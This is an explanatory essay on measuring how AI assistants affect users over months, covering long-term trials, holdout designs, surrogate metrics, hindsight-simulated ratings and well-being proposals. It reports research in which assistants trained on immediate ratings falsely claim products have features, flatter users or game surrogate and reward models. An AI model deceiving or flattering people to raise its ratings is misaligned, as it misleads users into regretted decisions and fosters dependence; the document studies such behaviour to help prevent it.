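DeepMind paid its participants $20 an hour and Kirk's team paid £12 an hour. Velez's team paid $4 for each week with at least ten conversations. These payments kept people in the trials. About 10% of DeepMind's participants dropped out, 91% of Kirk's reached the last session, and 81% of Velez's answered the final survey. Dropout was about equal across groups in all three trials, so it probably did not cause the differences between versions.

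Paying participants makes it harder to generalise the changes over time to ordinary users, who can leave when they get bored. Suppose half of an assistant's users like it 5 points more after a month, and the other half like it 15 points less. If the trial pays everyone to stay, average liking falls by 5 points. If the disappointed half leave, the average rises by 5 among those who remain. The declining appeal of Kirk's friendly versions might therefore never show up in a company's ratings, which would come increasingly from people who hadn't tired of them.

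The people who join may also be unusual. Velez's team emailed nearly five million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled.

Assigned topics can greatly exaggerate an effect. DeepMind chose each day's topic, and Kirk's participants picked from a list of 25. Velez's participants could talk about anything, which is largely why the covert arguments reached so few of them. When the same team told people to discuss social media, a biased assistant had about five times the effect that covert arguments about basic income had over eight weeks. A trial of relationship advice shows what can happen when someone asks for it every day, but it doesn't measure how many people do.

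None of the four trials had a group that used no AI. Their randomised comparisons between assistants are still sound, but the changes that all groups shared are hard to interpret. For example, comfort with human advice fell, but five days of thinking and answering questions about their relationships might have made people warier of asking a friend even if they had written in a diary instead of using an assistant.

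*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an older seven-day experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot every day and a control group did not. Loneliness fell in both groups, which means that much of the improvement among chatbot users was not due to the chatbot, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated its effect. Chatbot users still reported significantly less loneliness than the control group on four of the seven days.

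The result also depends on what the comparison group does. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared ten minutes a day with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, to ten minutes of word games. After three weeks, there was no significant overall difference in social health between the groups, which had 183 participants in total. Four weeks later, the researchers also checked who was still using the chatbot or playing the games, which is closer to measuring whether people want to continue than any question about sadness. In a trial with new college students, 404 Media reported, texting with a randomly chosen person had a significant effect on loneliness but talking to a chatbot did not. A chatbot could be as harmless as a word game and still leave someone lonelier than texting a stranger for the same ten minutes would.

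## Measuring and rewarding later outcomes

The trials of repeated use compared assistants for eight weeks at most, and researchers had to set up each trial specially. To learn how its assistant affects people over six months, a developer would need a method that works on an ordinary product. Google developed such a method for search advertisements more than ten years ago.

### How Google measured a change in its users

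People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore them, and people who see good ones become more willing to click. Google's researchers call these changes ads blindness and ads sightedness. They take months to develop, so a short A/B test of a page with more ads mostly shows people clicking out of old habits. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they isolated the change in habits:

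1. In a pre-period, two groups of users see the same search page, and the team checks that they behave alike.
2. For about three months, one group sees a changed page, for example with more ads, while the other keeps the usual one.
3. In a post-period, both groups see the same page again, and the team compares how often they click.

The post-period matters because the gap between the groups during the test has two parts:

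$$\text{gap}(t) = D(t) + L(t)$$

Here $D$ is the direct effect of seeing a different page and $L$ is the effect of what users have learned. $D$ is often much larger than $L$, and it varies with the season and other changes to the search system. The team found it basically impossible to model and subtract these variations. In the post-period $D$ is zero, so any remaining gap comes from learning.

Suppose people with the usual page click on 10 ads per 100 searches. People with extra ads click on 13 in the first week and 12 in the third month. That drop could be a change of habit or a seasonal dip. Then everyone goes back to the usual page, and the second group clicks on only 9 because they have learned to skip one in ten of the ads they would otherwise have clicked on.

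The team didn't want to wait three months for every answer, so it added another group. Each day it showed the changed page to a new random set of users, for that day only, and compared them with people who had been seeing it for weeks. Both groups saw the same page that day and differed only in what they had seen before.

As a result, Google changed its ad-ranking formula in 2011 to give more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years, because the learned effects were strong on phones. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business, whereas short tests might have supported showing more ads. The team's research paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, reports that users' habits depended mainly on the quality of the ads they had already seen or clicked.

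This design could also measure shifts in chatbot users' preferences. A developer could give two groups different versions of an assistant for three months, then give both the same version for a week and compare their ratings. If the group that had the more flattering version rates plain answers lower than the other group does, the flattery has changed what they want. Memory would complicate the comparison, because the same model would treat the two groups differently based on their stored profiles. The developer would have to switch memory off for that week, which users would notice.

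### A version that wins the first week

A short test of an assistant can miss effects that appear later. Suppose a developer gives 1,000 new users the current version and another 1,000 a warmer one, and follows both groups for six months.

| | Current version | Warmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Average active days in the first week | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| People still using it after six months | 600 | 540 |
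| Active days a week, among people still using it | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Active days a week, among everyone who started | 2.40 | 2.38 |
| People who regret a decision it encouraged | 80 | 130 |

In a seven-day test like Meta's, the warmer version wins by 10%. Part of that lead may come from people exploring something new. When Pinterest added notification badges, for example, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%.

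People who leave also distort the averages. The warmer version is still ahead among those who remain after six months, but its lead disappears when the developer counts everyone who started. Changed habits are harder to detect. Some of the 540 may come back so often because they have stopped asking anyone else for advice, and the developer would have to ask them to find out. Measuring the outcome in the last row also requires a survey, which has to include people who have left.

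If the developer had moved everyone to the warmer version after the first week, it would see only that 54% of new users stayed for six months. If it kept a holdout, a random group of users who stay on the old version, it would also see that 60% of that group stayed for six months. With 1,000 people in each group, a six-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most did not think long-term results commonly reverse short-term ones, and they suspected that published cases exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. Researchers at Microsoft, for instance, could not find one experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

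The exceptions include changes to content quality. Facebook switched off some of its quality rules, including the one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower and lost 0.5% of watch time within three weeks, but gained watch time by three months. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people worked harder to find what they wanted, gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* points out that the extra searching can look like success in a short test.

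Flattery is probably more like clickbait than like the colour of a button, so it is only modestly reassuring that effects rarely reverse in general. Even an effect that keeps its direction can be much bigger than a short test suggests. Workshop participants said that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily users takes about a month to reach half its eventual size. If it grows along a simple exponential curve, a seven-day test captures about 15% of the eventual effect.

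### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

Platforms often run more than 10,000 experiments a year and cannot wait six months for each result. Many use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a late outcome. The simplest is the early version of the same thing, such as active days this week in place of active days in six months. A surrogate index combines several early measures $S$ into a prediction $g(S)$ of the late outcome, using records of past users. The estimated long-term effect of a new version is then the difference between the two groups' average predictions:

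$$\text{estimated effect} = \overline{g(S)}_{\text{new}} - \overline{g(S)}_{\text{old}}$$

Predicting later outcomes from early data can work well for routine decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that, in tests at Netflix, an index based on two weeks of data led to the same decision as two months of data about 95% of the time. The index approved 65% of the changes that passed at two months (its recall), and 79% of the changes it approved also passed then (its precision). These figures imply that only about one change in ten passed, so a rule that rejected every change would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time. Netflix's researchers still thought the index was worthwhile because faster tests let them try more ideas.

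The prediction is reliable only if the early measures capture everything about the new version that affects the late outcome, and if early and late results are related in the same way as before. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) notes that the first condition can fail when people keep using the new version after the early measurements stop. People normally do keep using a new version of an assistant after that point.

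Suppose that, in the developer's old data, each extra active day in the first week was associated with 10 more people in 100 staying for six months. The warmer version adds 0.3 days, so the index predicts that 630 people will stay instead of 600, but only 540 do. The prediction fails because the warmer version brings people back for a different reason. In the old data, people came back early because they found the assistant useful or had free time, and the same people tended to stay.

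Training a model to raise the surrogate makes this kind of failure much more likely. A product team usually tries a feature for other reasons and then checks the surrogate, while reinforcement learning searches directly for responses that raise it, including responses unlike any in the old data. A participant in Sigerson's workshop described how a team could game a surrogate. If use on day seven predicts use on day 60, the team can send everyone a notification every seven days. Meta's version 12, which scored highly with its reward model but not with users, may have failed for a similar reason.

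Sigerson and colleagues recommend checking surrogates against at least a few long experiments, and preferably deriving them from such experiments rather than from records of past users. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term test.

Results from recommender systems are somewhat encouraging. Xu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, explain that return visits are hard to optimise directly because they are rare and only weakly linked to any one recommendation. But *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes a podcast recommender on a large streaming service that performed substantially better when its designers optimised it for results over weeks or months. Like return visits, those results describe how people use a product.

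### When people stay but might benefit from using it less

People who were annoyed by ads stopped clicking on them, so the measure Google cared about eventually fell when users were unhappy. But if an assistant makes people dependent, its retention could look better the longer the developer waits. If the warmer version in the example had kept 660 people instead of 540, a six-month test of retention would have confirmed the one-week result without showing why they stayed.

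Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, people in the two-week group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after they had gone back to using AI.

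For 84% of them, the most frequent use of AI was productivity, not company. Some said they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant. Their return to AI doesn't prove dependence, since they may have decided that the help outweighed the social drawbacks, or never noticed the drawbacks. They also knew they were in an experiment about giving up AI, which may have affected their answers. Everyone who came back would count as a success in retention figures, whatever their reason.

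### Rating advice after seeing what it led to

A developer could instead keep using ratings but collect them later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid the wait by showing the rater, either a person or a model, a simulation of what happened next.

In the main setting, a customer wants a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see the details of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. In ordinary training, the customer rates the conversation when it ends. An assistant that falsely says a television has 8K can earn a high rating because the customer doesn't yet know the claim is false. With hindsight simulation, the customer first decides whether to buy, then a second model determines whether the purchase meets the requirement, and the customer gives a rating after that.

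The difference between the two ratings is

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}\,[U(s)]$$

where $U(s)$ is how well things turn out for the customer in a possible state of the world $s$. The immediate rating averages over $b$, what the customer believes after the conversation, so the assistant can raise it by making the customer too optimistic. The hindsight rating averages over $P_W$, the simulator's view of the world. The simulator never sees the conversation, so a false claim can't influence it. The assistant has to raise this rating by helping the customer make a better choice.

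Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to help with shopping, recommend restaurants and advise on online courses. A larger Llama model acted as both the customer and the simulator. Each decision scored −1 if the chosen item failed the requirement, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid. For example, paying $1,500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 would score 0.67.

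After training for shopping on immediate ratings, Llama 2 received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' decisions scored −0.71 on average. When trained on hindsight ratings instead, it received an average rating of 0.41, and its customers' decisions scored 0.18 on average.

They then tested two versions of a Llama 3 model on 200 people, who tried to buy products that met assigned requirements.

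| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The researchers counted a purchase as regretted if the buyer wanted to return the item. An A/B test based on thumbs-up ratings would have shown almost no difference between these two assistants, although one led far more people to buy something they regretted.

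The method depends on the simulator, and outcomes were easy to simulate here because each television either had the feature or didn't. The researchers also tried a weaker simulator, the same small model they were training, which predicted outcomes less accurately but still gave a positive decision score of 0.12. This suggests that random mistakes do limited harm.

Consistent mistakes may be more serious. If Ines asks about the lease on her café, the simulator has to predict a year of rent, customers and staff. If it predicts that most new cafés will do well, it will reward an assistant for telling people to sign, even though the conversation did not affect the forecast. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for complicated decisions with several stages.

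Hindsight also doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. The customer wants 8K both before and after the purchase, so looking back can correct a false belief. But Bob came to love conspiracy theories, so he would look back on his conversion and give it the highest rating.

### Two proposals for assistants

Mitchell and colleagues at Google have proposed a broader programme that would include ways to measure how people change over months of use, long-running collections of conversations, and training methods that use both. They would start with established questionnaires on matters such as dependence, loneliness and confidence in one's own abilities, then try to estimate the same things from what users write. Developers could include the estimates in the training reward, use them to set limits that a model must not cross, or use them as warnings that prompt the assistant to change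 its behaviour during use.

They acknowledge that a person who never mentions loneliness may still be lonely, and that many existing scales have a Western bias. Trials can identify causes, but people drop out. Ordinary records show natural use but not causes, and simulated users become less realistic as conversations go on. Companies also own most of the records that researchers would need.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a narrower proposal in the position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They want providers to offer at least one optional mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant should do a task, think it through with them, or challenge them as a coach would. Users who opted in to follow-up would answer short questions days or weeks later. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate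 the assistant, then to train it if the answers proved valid.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a person who keeps asking what an ambiguous message from a romantic interest means. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but over several weeks such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. The paper describes three training signals that could detect this. The one that takes the fewest resources scores each reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from a conversation so far. The third, which takes the most resources, compares whole courses of conversation by how much people later regret them.

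That predictor is a surrogate, so an assistant could learn to exploit it. Potential-based shaping reduces the risk by rewarding each step only for the change in the prediction, then adding the difference between the real outcome and the last prediction. Suppose the forecast for a conversation starts at 6 out of 10 and flattery lifts it to 9, which earns the assistant 3 points. A month later the user rates the outcome at 4, and the assistant loses 5 points. The total is −2, the same as if the forecast had gone straight from 6 to 4, so the assistant gained nothing by misleading the predictor. This works only if the user answers the follow-up and the developer asked about the right outcome.

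### Paternalism, privacy and cost

People may reasonably object to a company deciding what is good for them and training an assistant to steer them towards it. Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode they propose would be optional, and that the assistant would give reasons when it disagreed with users and let them overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still influence people.

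Making the mode optional answers much of this objection but limits how many people it could help. When Ibrahim's team let people choose from unlabelled assistants, more than half picked the sycophantic one. Someone absorbed in a delusion also seems unlikely to switch on a coach. Most people would presumably keep the default assistant, which the proposal would not change.

Another option is to let users set the goal. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), which is about recommender systems, defines long-term value by users' considered, forward-looking preferences and suggests asking users for these directly. An assistant could then remind Ines that she wanted to keep her savings, even on a day when she would rather hear praise. But her considered goals can change too, for good or bad reasons, and a developer who holds her to the old ones faces the problem of reward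 lock-in.

Developers could also use later outcomes as a veto instead of a target. They would keep training for immediate helpfulness but refuse to release a version that increased regret or loneliness in a held-back comparison. This would involve less steering, since they would not be training the assistant to improve people's lives according to a formula. It would also optimise for the measure less strongly than reinforcement learning does.

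Either approach would require sensitive data. To connect a conversation about a marriage with the state of that marriage three months later, a company has to store both. Anderson and colleagues want this data collection to be voluntary and minimal. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking for consent again as a study goes on and using privacy techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random noise to data before it leaves a person's device. The noise makes individual answers less useful for training but can leave group averages accurate, which is another point in favour of the veto.

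Delay may be the biggest problem with measuring later outcomes. By the time a six-month result arrives, the developer may have replaced the model several times. Developers can still learn from the result which training methods tend to cause harm, but it comes too late to protect the people who used that version. Follow-ups also miss people who don't reply, and those who left because the assistant harmed them may be the least likely to answer.

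Even with perfect data, people would disagree about how to combine the results. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues scored ten models on 809 measures of whether their behaviour supports or undermines human flourishing. The rankings changed with the weight given to different measures. Those scores came from simulated conversations, but real outcomes would raise the same difficulty. In Zhao's experiment, two weeks without AI made people less lonely and presumably slowed some of their work. A developer that wanted a single number for well-being would have to decide how to weigh loneliness against productivity.

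### What developers do now

No chatbot developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a model on outcomes measured weeks or months after a conversation. OpenAI has not published the measure of long-term usefulness that it was working on in August 2025. Anthropic studied a random sample of a million Claude.ai conversations, about 6% of which sought personal guidance. It used what it learned about excessive praise and validation when training Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The research examined the assistant's replies and did not track what happened to the people who received them.

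For *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with records of their use (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). How much time people spent with Claude was almost unrelated to their well-being. People who used AI deliberately, rather than out of habit, tended to report higher well-being, but people whose lives are going well may find it easier to be deliberate.

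According to the Chinese news site Huxiu, the only measure of well-being that changed significantly over the six months was people's sense of their own capability, which fell from 4.21 to 4.12. Among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the average, and a quarter of that age group said some of their skills had declined. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Claude caused the decline. If people who feel less capable use the assistant more often, anyone judging it by retention would count this change as an improvement.
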